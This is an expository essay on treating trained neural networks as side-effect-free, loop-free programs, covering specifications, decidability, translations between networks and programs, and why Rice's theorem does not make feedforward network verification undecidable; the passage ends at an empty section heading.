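# Neural networks as side-effect-free programs, and what program verification theory implies for verifying them

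## The basic terms of networks, programs and verification

A trained neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps, so it is a kind of program. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can answer every question about what programs do. Does that limit also apply to proofs about networks?

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program does what it should, and it is about as old as the computer. In 1949, Alan Turing proved a routine for the factorial function correct, one instruction at a time. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) recounts this proof and treats neural networks as programs too. Verification is being extended to networks because engineers want to use them in cars, aircraft and medical diagnosis, where a good score on past examples may not be enough.

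### Feedforward networks

A neural network maps one list of numbers to another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix A of weights, adds a vector b of constants, and applies an activation function f, which gives f(Ax + b). In a feedforward network, the output of one layer is the input of the next, the computation passes through each layer once, and nothing carries over between runs. A network with layers L₁, L₂ and L₃ therefore computes L₃(L₂(L₁(x))). Training sets the numbers in A and b, which then stay fixed.

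Without activation functions, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. A very common activation function is ReLU, defined as max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph has two straight pieces, so a network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is a smooth curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh, (e^(2x) − 1)/(e^(2x) + 1), does the same for the range from −1 to 1. Both contain an exponential, which matters a good deal for what anyone can prove about networks that use them.

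Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) contain a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs and three ReLU nodes, which compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). The output adds the first two and subtracts the third, and the result is always the larger of x₁ and x₂. Bollig then keeps the shape and changes the weights to less tidy ones:

```
h1 = relu( 0.33*x1 + 0.20*x2)
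h2 = relu(-0.10*x1 + 1.13*x2)
h3 = relu( 1.03*x1 - 1.03*x2)
y  = 0.24*h1 + 0.84*h2 + 0.97*h3 + 0.07
```

It is much harder to see what this network does. On the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, so it looks like a slightly inaccurate maximum function. For any input, some of the ReLU nodes are on (they pass a positive number through) and the others are off. The activation pattern records which nodes are on, and as long as it stays the same, the whole network is one linear formula.

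### Side effects and loops

The four lines above already read as code. Two properties of such code matter for verification, and they are easy to run together.

A side effect is anything a program does besides returning its result, such as changing a stored variable or writing to a file. This function adds each input to a list kept outside it:

```
def running_total(x):
    seen.append(x); return sum(seen)
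```

With an empty list to start from, the call `running_total(5)` returns 5 the first time and 10 the second. Its answer depends on history. A side-effect-free program has no effect other than to return an output determined by its input:

```
def relu(x):
    return max(0, x)
```

A loop-free program has no loops or recursion, or only loops whose number of rounds is fixed in advance. The loop below counts as loop-free, because a programmer could replace it with three copies of its second line:

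```
for i in range(3):
    x = relu(x - 1)
```

Compare a loop that runs until some condition fails:

```
while x < 100:
    x = x * x
```

The loop stops after three rounds when it starts from 2, but never stops when it starts from 1. A side-effect-free function could contain this loop, so the absence of side effects does not guarantee that a program finishes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computability and Complexity*, programs restricted to bounded iteration always halt and can still compute every function that anyone could feasibly compute. To compute everything a computer can compute in principle, they also need unbounded search, which makes it possible for a program to run forever.

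Feedforward networks fall on the safe side of both lines. Recurrent networks are less clear-cut. They process a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time and carry a memory forward. Albarghouthi points out that the number of rounds equals the length of the input, so it is known before the run starts. But it varies between inputs, so one recurrent network represents an infinite family of loop-free programs.

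### Specifications, reachability and testing

Verification requires a specification, which consists of a precondition P that picks out the inputs of interest and a postcondition Q that the outputs must satisfy. In verification papers, f usually denotes the function that the whole network computes. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem as deciding whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every x.

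To check that every x satisfying P leads to an output satisfying Q, verifiers mostly search for a counterexample, an x for which P(x) holds but Q(f(x)) fails. This search is a reachability problem, which *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) defines as the question whether some input in a given set leads to an output in a given set. Here the input set contains every x that satisfies P, and the output set contains the unsafe outputs, where Q fails. The property holds exactly when no input in the first set leads to an output in the second. If Q combines several requirements that must all hold, violating any one of them is enough, so a verifier can pose a separate reachability problem for each.

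For Bollig's second network, P could be the condition that both inputs lie between 0 and 100, and Q the condition that the output does not exceed 100. A true maximum function would satisfy this specification, and the network satisfies it on the three test inputs above. But on the input (100, 0) the network returns 107.9, which violates Q. All three tests left the node h2 on, whereas this input switches it off, so a different linear formula applies. More tests might or might not have found the fault.

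If we narrow P so that both inputs lie between 50 and 100, h1 and h2 are always on, and only h3 can change, depending on whether x₁ is larger than x₂. That leaves two activation patterns, each covering a triangle of inputs. The network computes a linear formula on each triangle, so its output is largest at a corner. At the four corners of the square it returns 49.69, 99.41, 99.55 and 99.31, so the output never exceeds 99.55 and the property is proved. Unlike testing, this covers all of the infinitely many inputs, because the argument about corners extends the four evaluations to the rest. Sälzer and Lange make the general point that testing and adversarial attacks (deliberate searches for inputs that fool a network) cannot guarantee the absence of errors, whereas formal verification can.

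Specifications for real systems often have the same form. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a network that advises an aircraft on how to avoid a collision, and its engineers wrote nine properties for it. Albarghouthi describes one whose precondition is that the intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, while the network's own aircraft is fast. The network picks the action with the lowest score, and the postcondition is that the score for taking no action stays below 1,500.

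Few tasks have engineers who can write such rules, which is partly why local robustness is the most studied property. It requires that small changes to a particular input make only small changes to the output. For a fixed input x̂ and small constants ε and δ, Cordeiro and colleagues write that for every x, if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε then ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ, where the double bars denote distance. For a classifier, a network that assigns its input to one of several categories, the usual requirement is that the category stays the same.

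Albarghouthi's example is an image of a handwritten 7 with 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The precondition admits every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1, and the postcondition is that the network gives all of them the same label. Exhaustive testing is infeasible, because trying only the lightest and darkest permitted value of each pixel would already require 2^784 images, or about 10^236. The property can be stated without defining what a 7 looks like, but it covers only images close to this one, and a network that labels all of them a 1 also satisfies it.

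### Decidability and cost

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one algorithm answers every question in the class correctly in finite time. It is semi-decidable if an algorithm eventually confirms every yes but may run forever when the answer is no. The standard example is whether a program halts. Running a program that halts will eventually confirm that it does, but a program still running after a year might halt later or might never halt. If a second algorithm could confirm every no, running the two side by side would decide the class. Turing proved that no such second algorithm exists for halting.

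Undecidability applies to a class of questions, which informal arguments about AI often overlook. Any single yes-or-no question is trivially decidable, because it has a fixed answer and some program prints that answer, even if nobody knows which answer is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and halts if it finds one. For more than three centuries no mathematician could tell whether such a search would ever end. Andrew Wiles then proved the theorem, which means the machine never halts, so a program that just prints "no" would have been correct all along. (Logicians also call a single statement undecidable when a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute it, but that is a different notion.) An undecidability theorem therefore rules out a single algorithm that works for every member of a class, but still allows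 a proof about a particular network, such as one used in a car.

A decidable question can still take too many steps to answer in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* distinguishes problems that are decidable in principle from those that are feasible, roughly meaning that an algorithm can solve them in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. One example is deciding whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up to exactly 1,000. Checking a proposed selection only requires adding it up, but finding one may mean going through an exponential number of candidates. In coNP, the no answers have short certificates. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP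 translates efficiently into it, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

Verification fits this scheme because a counterexample is a certificate. For ReLU networks with linear specifications, Bollig shows that reachability is NP-complete and that deciding whether a property holds for all inputs is coNP-complete, so both problems are decidable. Decidability depends on the class of systems, however. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a result by Agarwal (2026) that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for feedforward networks and undecidable for architectures that can run arbitrary programs.

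### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if it proves every true property in the class it handles, given enough time. Soundness or completeness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a tool can be sound by always answering "unknown" or complete by always answering "proved".

The corner argument above is sound and complete for its small network, but it needs a separate check for every activation pattern that can occur. Tracking only the range of each node takes less computation. With both inputs between 50 and 100, h1 lies between 26.5 and 53, h2 between 46.5 and 108, and h3 between 0 and 51.5. Adding up the largest values gives an upper bound of about 153.5 on the output. This bound is correct, so the method is sound. But the method is incomplete, because the output does stay below 100 and the bound is too loose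 to prove it. The bound is loose because it does not account for the fact that h2 and h3 cannot both be at their largest for the same input. Albarghouthi's textbook divides the field into complete verification, which solves exact constraints, and approximate verification, which computes with sets that may be too large.

No verifier for an undecidable class can be sound, complete and certain to finish, because it would then decide the class. Such a verifier does exist for any decidable class, though it may be too slow to use in practice.

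### Four views

Researchers have taken four views of what this theory means for networks. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) treats AI systems as ordinary programs, so the halting-problem argument and its undecidability result apply to them too. Sälzer and Lange find verification decidable but computationally demanding, as does Bollig in the chapters on feedforward networks. Cordeiro and colleagues would ideally verify the program that actually runs, including its rounded arithmetic, rather than an idealised description of it. Leucker, in *Formal verification of neural networks?*, argues that machine learning is popular because the tasks it handles have no formal specification, and that this lack is therefore the main obstacle to verification.

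## How a feedforward network is written as a program, and a program as a network

The four views differ on what follows from treating a network as a program, but a mechanical procedure can turn a feedforward network into one. The reverse procedure works only for some programs, and the resulting network can be far larger than the original program.

### From network to program

To translate a feedforward network into a program, the procedure goes through the nodes in layer order, so that each node's inputs are computed before the node itself. For each node, it writes an assignment that computes the weighted sum of the inputs plus the node's bias. If the node is a ReLU, an if-statement then replaces a negative sum with zero. Output nodes often have no activation function, in which case the program returns their sums unchanged. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) contains an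 early explicit version of this translation, in which the program is meant to give the same output as the network for every input.

Bollig's network for the maximum of two numbers becomes this program:

```
def maximum(x1, x2):
    z1 = x1 - x2
    if z1 > 0: h1 = z1
    else:      h1 = 0
    z2 = x2
    if z2 > 0: h2 = z2
    else:      h2 = 0
    z3 = -x2
    if z3 > 0: h3 = z3
    else:      h3 = 0
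    y = h1 + h2 - h3
    return y
```

On the input (3, 2) the three sums are 1, 2 and −2, so h1 = 1, h2 = 2 and h3 = 0, and the program returns 3. On (−5, −1) the sums are −4, −1 and 1, so h1 = 0, h2 = 0 and h3 = 1, and the program returns −1.

The code has four weighted sums and three if-statements. In general, a network with N ReLU nodes and m outputs gives N + m weighted sums and N if-statements. Every run carries out 2N + m assignments and N comparisons, whatever the input. The sums get longer as connections are added, so the program's length is roughly proportional to the number of weights. A network with a billion weights gives an enormous program with the same simple structure.

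Execution only moves forward and no line runs twice, so the program always terminates. It is deterministic because each line uses only arithmetic and comparison on the inputs, the constants and the results of earlier lines. It has no side effects because its variables exist only during the call and it never changes the weights. None of this holds for training, a separate program that repeatedly changes the weights, often until some stopping condition is met.

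Other feedforward designs need little extra work. Bollig notes that a convolutional network, the usual type for images, fits the same definition once the missing connections get a weight of zero. A sigmoid node needs no if-statement and can be written as a single line, such as `h = 1/(1 + exp(-z))`. A program for a network with only sigmoid nodes therefore has a single path, and the exponential function, rather than branching, makes it difficult to verify.

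### Activation patterns as program paths

A path is the series of branches that one run of a program takes. Three if-statements allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths on paper, and each of them corresponds to one activation pattern of the network:

| h1 | h2 | h3 | Inputs that follow the path | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | off | x₂ > 0 and x₁ > x₂ | x₁ |
| off | on | off | x₂ > 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₂ |
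| on | off | on | x₂ < 0 and x₁ > x₂ | x₁ |
| off | off | on | x₂ < 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₂ |
| on | off | off | x₂ = 0 and x₁ > 0 | x₁ |
| off | off | off | x₂ = 0 and x₁ ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | on | on | none | – |
| off | on | on | none | – |

No input follows the last two paths, because x₂ would have to be positive and negative at once. Two more paths require x₂ to be zero, so their inputs lie on a line. The function is continuous, so the formulas on either side of that line also give the right values on it. The other four paths each cover a region of the plane, and a proof that the network always returns the maximum needs only those four cases.

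A computer can fill in such a table by symbolic execution, which means running the program on symbols instead of numbers. Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, work through one path of a small network whose first layer computes x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. They keep track of a matrix that describes the current values as linear formulas of the input, and a path condition that starts as "true". On the path that the input (1, 0) follows, the first ReLU is on, so the matrix stays the same and the path condition becomes x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. The second ReLU is off, so its row of the matrix becomes zero and the condition tightens to x₁ − x₂ > 0. Following this one path shows that every input with x₁ > x₂ produces the hidden values (x₁ − x₂, 0).

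Each ReLU node doubles the number of conceivable paths through the program, but many of those paths may be impossible for any input to take. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) reports experiments suggesting that the number of possible paths is closer to Nⁿ, where N is the number of nodes and n the number of inputs. For 300 nodes and five inputs, that is about 2.4 trillion paths, compared with 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) if every path were possible. The estimate is this much lower only when the network has few inputs. For an image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, it is 300⁷⁸⁴, which is far larger than 2³⁰⁰ and so gives no reason to expect that only a few paths are possible.

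### Existing translations and what they found

In *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, Böing, Howar and colleagues at TU Dortmund University tested whether listing the possible paths helps with verification. They translate networks into what they call sequential linear programs, which use only multiplication, addition and calls to small functions such as `relu`. DSE stands for dynamic symbolic execution, which explores the branches one after another and uses a constraint solver to check whether any input satisfies the conditions so far. If none does, every path that begins this way is impossible, and the tool drops them all at once. Their example is a pair of ReLU nodes that receive the same input with opposite weights and so can't both be on, like h2 and h3 in the maximum network.

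The first test network had 19 ReLUs and therefore 2¹⁹ = 524,288 potential paths. Listing all of them and then checking which were possible was infeasible. The best strategy was to check after each layer and run the checks in parallel.

The second network had 38 ReLUs, which in theory gives about 275 billion paths. Böing and colleagues gave two standard solvers the whole task of verifying one simple condition on the outputs. MathSAT took 43 minutes and Z3 took more than five days. The researchers' own method took 15 hours to find the possible paths, and then 5 minutes and 25 seconds to check the condition on each of them.

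MathSAT was clearly the better choice for a single property. But the list of paths depends only on the network, so it can be reused for any number of properties. If every property took as long as this one, the path method would overtake MathSAT at the 24th. The path method, which used Z3 as its own solver, was several times faster than Z3 alone, although some of that gain may come from parallel work on a server with 72 processors. The experiment covered one property on one small network, with an implementation that the researchers call very unoptimised, so I would not read much into the exact times. It does show that a network's paths can be worth computing once and reusing.

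Engineers who run networks on small devices already generate such programs routinely. The tools onnx2c and keras2c convert a network from a common file format, or from the Keras library, into standalone C code. Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroCodeBench*, used both to build a benchmark of 32 networks and 607 safety properties for general software verifiers. They avoided the mainstream libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow because these mix several languages and interpret the network at run time, which suits testing but not automated proof. For networks from an existing verification competition, they also turned each specification into a short `main()` function with a precondition and a postcondition, so that a C verifier could check the whole task as ordinary code. Some of their networks are recurrent and feed their output back between one and four times, but because the number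 of rounds is fixed, these too are loop-free programs.

If a translator contains mistakes, a proof about the code may not apply to the network. *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026) reduces this risk with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The paper defines feedforward networks both as graphs whose vertices are neurons, as in textbooks, and as sequences of layers, as in TensorFlow. The layered definition has a list version, which runs faster and suits proofs about a particular network, and a matrix version, which suits proofs about networks in general. Isabelle has checked that the definitions give the same results for the networks that both can represent.

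An Isabelle import command reads a network trained in TensorFlow and turns it into a formal definition. In one example, the weights file is 12 bytes long and holds three numbers, which decode to weights of about −4.73 and −4.61 and a constant of about 2.27. Isabelle then treats them as exact real numbers. The importer is ordinary code, however, so a decoding error could give Isabelle a different network from the trained one.

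### Which programs become networks

The opposite direction runs into trouble with a very short program:

```
def step(x):
    if x > 0: return 1
    else:     return 0
```

The output jumps from 0 to 1 as x passes zero. Linear formulas and ReLUs are continuous, and so is any combination of them, so no ReLU network computes this function for all real numbers. The if-statements in the maximum program cause no jump because both branches give zero at the boundary. A classifier's final step, which turns scores into a label, does jump, so it has to be written outside the ReLU network, in a few lines of ordinary code.

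*Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (Wang and Basu, 2026) recounts that every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function, and that every such function can be computed by a ReLU network. A program can therefore be written as a ReLU network if the function it computes is continuous and piecewise linear. *ReLU Neural Networks of Polynomial Size for Exact Maximum Flow Computation* (Hertrich and Sering, 2021) describes a corresponding programming language, Max-Affine Arithmetic Programs. These programs can compute weighted sums and maxima and repeat instructions a fixed number of times, but they have no if-statements. A program of size s can be converted into a network with s nodes, and a network with s nodes can be converted into a program of size at most 4s.

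Giving up if-statements can require a new algorithm. The maximum flow problem is to find how much can pass through a network of pipes with limited capacities. A classic method repeatedly looks for a route with spare capacity, and raising one capacity from zero to a tiny amount can switch it to a completely different route. A ReLU network can't reproduce that jump, so it can't follow the method step by step. Hertrich and Sering designed a method without if-statements, which gives a network whose size grows no faster than m²n² for m pipes and n junctions. They also built a network that computes the smallest total weight of any set of links connecting n points, and its size grows no faster than n³. No ReLU network can output the set itself, because a tiny change in one weight can change which links belong to it.

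*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) proves that two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) are enough to reproduce any ReLU network exactly. Many researchers had suspected that the number of layers had to grow with the number of inputs. For example, the obvious way to find the largest of eight numbers is a knockout tournament with three rounds, which takes three hidden layers. In August 2026, two months before the proof, Wang and Basu reported networks that do this for up to eight numbers with two hidden layers, which they discovered by solving systems of as many as 21,953 equations. In program terms, the proof means that two stages of if-statements always suffice if the stages can be wide enough. The width can be extreme. In the construction in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (2026), the second layer for the maximum of N numbers has up to 2^O(N log N) nodes.

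#### Programs on whole numbers

The jump problem disappears if the inputs are whole numbers, because the network's output between them doesn't matter. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2024), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, use this to translate "simple neural programs", which resemble a small part of Python, into networks. Variables hold non-negative integers or truth values, and the statements include addition, comparison, one-line if-statements and for-loops, but not while-loops or recursion. If every input lies between 1 and N, and no variable exceeds some bound B, then some ReLU network agrees with the program on all of those inputs.

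Their construction gives each variable a node that carries its current value from layer to layer, and turns each statement into a few layers that update these values. A test such as x > 3 becomes ReLU(x − 3) − ReLU(x − 4), which is 0 for whole numbers up to 3 and 1 for whole numbers from 4 up. It would return 0.5 at x = 3.5, but the variables hold only whole numbers.

An if-statement that picks a when the condition c is 1, and b when c is 0, becomes

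ReLU((2c − 1)B + a) + ReLU((1 − 2c)B + b) − B.

With B = 10, a = 2 and b = 5, the formula gives 12 + 0 − 10 = 2 when c is 1, and 0 + 15 − 10 = 5 when c is 0. B is large enough to make the unwanted value negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 for it.

Loops add the most to the network's size. The number of rounds may depend on the input, but a feedforward network has a fixed number of layers, so the construction contains B + 1 copies of the loop body. Once the loop should have ended, the remaining copies leave the variables unchanged. When loops are nested, their numbers of copies multiply. One of the example programs tests whether n is prime by multiplying all pairs of numbers from 2 to n, and each multiplication is a loop of additions. For n = 100, the program performs about 500,000 additions. Products reach 10,000, so each of the three nested loops needs at least 10,001 copies of its body, and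 the innermost addition appears about a trillion times in the network.

The copies are identical, so the network still has a short description, which Chatterjee and Sudijono needed for their results about learning. But a verification tool that examines nodes one by one would have to go through all trillion of them. The input must also be bounded. A larger N requires a new, deeper network, and a while-loop without any bound has no feedforward equivalent of this kind, so imitating arbitrary programs takes a network that runs repeatedly.

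#### Programs on bits

Real computers store every number in a fixed number of bits, which allows a closer match between networks and programs. *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks* (Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto, 2023) translates between networks and Boolean programs, which consist of rules such as "X becomes Y and not Z". With 0 for false and 1 for true, "Y and Z" is ReLU(Y + Z − 1), and "not Y" is ReLU(1 − 2Y). A feedforward Boolean program of size s becomes a network with a number of nodes proportional to s, or at most proportional to s² if connections aren't allowed to skip layers.

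In the other direction, a feedforward network with N nodes and L connections becomes a Boolean program whose size is proportional to N + L, as long as the number format and the complexity of the activation functions stay fixed. The constant of proportionality may be large, because the general bound contains a polynomial in the format's precision that comes to about 360,000 for 24 binary digits. Size still grows linearly in both directions, so on machine numbers, feedforward networks and loop-free Boolean programs can compute the same functions at broadly similar sizes.

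### What "equivalent" means

Here, a network and a program are equivalent if they compute the same function, meaning that in exact arithmetic they give the same output for every input in an agreed range. Chatterjee and Sudijono use the whole numbers from 1 to N as that range. An equivalent network and program can still differ in size and running time, as in the example of the trillion copies of one addition.

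Rounding can make the maximum program return the wrong result. On the input (1, −10¹⁷), it should return 1, but in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic it returns 0, because 10¹⁷ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁷. Rounding can also expand what a network can compute. In exact arithmetic, layers without an activation function are equivalent to a single linear layer, but Ahvonen and colleagues prove that in floating-point arithmetic such layers can simulate any network in their setting.

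A language model typically assigns a probability to each possible next word, and other software then draws one at random. Two runs on the same text may differ, so the system as a whole is not a function of the text, even though the network that computes the probabilities is. The usual remedy is to pass the random numbers in as an extra input. This makes the program deterministic, but the specification must then cover every possible draw or set a limit on how often failures may occur.

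Stored state has a similar remedy. The `running_total` function from earlier kept a list outside itself, and a programmer can hand that list over explicitly instead:

```
def running_total(x, seen):
    new = seen + [x]
    return sum(new), new
```

Now the same two inputs always give the same two outputs. A network with memory can be rewritten in the same way, which makes each step free of side effects. The rewriting does not limit the number of steps, and a proof about one step may establish little about a thousand steps.

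### Is a list of weights really a program?

Some researchers object to calling a network a program. Bollig writes that networks are not programs in the usual sense, because a machine writes or trains them, but adds that they follow precise instructions and can in principle be formally verified. Brucker and Stell point out a practical problem with certification. The strictest safety and security standards require a formal specification, and engineers must be able to trace each requirement through to the tests of the finished system. The tools for this work depend on human-readable code, which a trained network lacks.

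This problem remains after translation. Bollig's two networks from the previous section become programs that differ only in their constants. A reader of the tidy version can see that x₁ − x₂ and x₂ add up to x₁, but nobody can say which requirement the 0.33 in the first line of the other version serves. Machine code is just as hard to read, but it usually comes with source code that shows what the programmer intended, whereas the weights come only with training data.

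A proof doesn't need to explain why each weight has its value, though. The earlier corner argument about the untidy network needed only an exact description of what the network computes, which the code provides, and a bound that a person had chosen beforehand.

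## The view that undecidability carries over to networks

If a feedforward network is a program, theorems about all programs should apply to it too. The best known of these theorems are negative results, and whether they are an obstacle to verifying networks depends on exactly what they rule out.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Suppose a programmer had written a function `halts(p, x)` that takes the text of any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly reports whether p halts on x. Another programmer could then write this:

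```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True: pass
    else:
        return 0
```

Suppose we run `contrary` on its own text. If `halts` returns yes, `contrary` loops forever, and if `halts` returns no, `contrary` returns 0 and stops. Either way `halts` is wrong, so no such function can exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with programs as rows and their texts as columns, the diagonal shows what each program does on its own text, and `contrary` does the opposite. The argument requires a language in which a program can run any other program and can also loop forever.

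Most specifications do not mention halting, but Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that this makes little difference. Take the requirement from the earlier example that the output never exceeds 100, and suppose an algorithm could check it for every program. To find out whether some program a halts on an input i, we could give the algorithm this text:

```
def t(x):
    a(i)
    return 101
```

If a halts on i, then `t` returns 101 and violates the requirement. If a runs forever, `t` never returns anything, so it never returns more than 100. Checking `t` would therefore solve the halting problem, so the checker cannot exist either.

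The same technique works for a very wide range of properties. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, call a property extensional if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. Robustness to small changes in input is extensional, whereas running time is not, because a fast and a slow program can compute the same function. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice's theorem states that every nontrivial extensional property of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, is undecidable.

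### What a proof system can and cannot prove

Rice's theorem is about algorithms that must decide, without help, whether any given program has a certain property. A programmer who wants to prove one program correct can use a proof system instead. The classic one is Hoare logic, which Tony Hoare published in 1969. Its statements have the form {P} program {Q}, meaning that if P holds beforehand and the program finishes, Q holds afterwards. Albarghouthi writes specifications for networks in the same three-part form.

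The rules of Hoare logic are mechanical for assignments and if-statements. For y ≤ 100 to hold after `y = h1 + h2 - h3`, h1 + h2 − h3 ≤ 100 must hold before it, which we get by replacing y with the right-hand side. Loops are harder because someone has to find an invariant, a statement that stays true from one round to the next. In the earlier loop that squares x while x is below 100, "x is even" is an invariant, since the square of an even number is even. So if x starts even and the loop ends, x is an even number of at least 100. For example, x ends at 256 if it starts at 2. The loop never ends if x starts at 0, but that conclusion is still true because it only covers runs that end.

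Hoare logic cannot prove every true statement of this kind. *Relative Completeness of Incorrectness Separation Logic* (2025) gives a short argument using `skip`, a command that does nothing. The statement {true} skip {A} is true exactly when A is true. If A can be any statement about whole-number arithmetic, a complete proof system for programs would also prove every truth of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system with mechanically checkable proofs can do that.

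The program in this argument does nothing, so the gap comes from arithmetic rather than from the rules about programs. Stephen Cook made this precise in the 1970s by showing that Hoare logic is relatively complete. *Making Relational Hoare Logic Alignment Complete* (2022) explains this to mean that the rules can derive any true statement about a program, given an oracle that decides which implications between statements like P and Q are true. The language of those statements must also be able to express weakest preconditions, the least that must hold before the program runs for Q to hold afterwards. *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) states the theorem for while programs, which can contain unbounded loops.

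No algorithm can serve as the oracle for whole-number arithmetic with addition and multiplication. A ReLU network's program, however, has no loops, so verifying it requires no loop invariants. Pushing a linear postcondition back through the code produces only statements of linear real arithmetic, which an algorithm can decide.

Informal discussions often merge three separate claims about all this:

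- No algorithm decides correctness for all programs.
- No sound proof system proves every correct program correct.
- An algorithm can always check whether a given proof is valid.

The claim about proof systems follows from the claim about algorithms, at least for requirements such as "never returns more than 100". Running the program on more and more inputs for more and more steps will eventually find any violation. If every correct program had a proof, a search through all possible proofs would eventually find that proof. Running the two searches side by side would then decide the requirement for every program, which Rice's theorem rules out.

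*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) considers verifiers that may answer "well-behaved" (here, that the program always halts), "not well-behaved" or "don't know". For any verifier that never makes a mistake, the paper constructs a well-behaved program that the verifier cannot call well-behaved. The construction restates Gödel's proof, using a program that refers to the verifier's answer about that same program. People who know that the verifier is accurate can still work out that this program halts, and a different verifier could certify it. More generally, every well-behaved program has some accurate verifier that can certify it.

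Checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs a good job for language models, since the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The search for a valid proof may still never succeed.

### The argument, and who defends it

The view that undecidability carries over to networks rests on a short argument:

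1. A feedforward network is a program.
2. No algorithm decides, for every program, whether it meets its specification.
3. Therefore, no algorithm decides, for every feedforward network, whether it meets its specification.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues come close to asserting this view in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), the published version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They write that AI systems "are actually computer programs" and conclude from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. By "aligned" they mean that a computable judge approves the model's output for every input. They give "Does this neural network-based AI ever reach a certain internal state?" as an example of a question that no general method can answer.

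But a few pages later they exempt feedforward networks. Such a network always halts, and if its input is always L bits long, a computer could in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and show each result to the judge. They call this case decidable but intractable.

Other papers limit the claim in similar ways. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to AGI, which it treats as able to carry out any computation, and exempts narrow AI that works within decidable mathematical structures. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* derives undecidable behaviour from the work of Gödel and Turing, but only for a "sufficiently expressive" AI system. None of these papers argues that undecidability carries over to feedforward networks, although a reader who saw only their abstracts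 could easily conclude that it does.

### Why the conclusion does not follow

Both premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow, because an undecidable class can contain decidable subclasses. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever returns 7. For programs that consist of a single line such as `return 5`, anyone can tell by reading the line. The same argument would wrongly imply that this is impossible, since one-line programs are also programs.

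Any algorithm that verified all programs would also verify all networks, since we could translate each network into a program and then run the algorithm on it. This translation doesn't show that undecidability carries over from programs to networks. Albarghouthi also starts from the premise that neural networks are programs, but concludes more hopefully that the methods computer scientists developed for proving things about programs may work on networks.

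Undecidability carries over from programs to networks only if every program in some undecidable class can be translated into a network whose verification result also holds for the program. Feedforward networks allow no such translation, because their fixed number of layers cannot reproduce a while-loop with no bound on its iterations.

The proof by Melo and colleagues depends on this missing translation. To find out whether a machine M halts on an input i, they build a new machine that first simulates M on i and then behaves in an aligned way. The proof works if the new machine belongs to the class of models under discussion. A feedforward network cannot be that machine, because it has a fixed number of layers and M may run for any number of steps.

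Their more informal argument fails at the same point. It involves a model that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicted. Suppose the verifier reads every weight of a network, one per step. To reproduce this run on its own weights, a network would need at least one weight per step, plus extra weights to reverse the prediction, so it would need more weights than it has. Melo and colleagues note that the contrary model must be at least as large as the verifier. For feedforward networks, this is a reason the paradox does not arise.

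*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) uses Rice's theorem more safely, to study whether an algorithm can always reverse-engineer a neural circuit. Before applying the theorem, the paper proves that its class of circuits can compute anything a Turing machine can. This is true because nodes in these circuits can compute any computable function and hold values from an infinite set. Real feedforward networks satisfy neither assumption in the form needed, since each node computes a simple fixed formula and runs once.

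### Which condition of Rice's theorem fails

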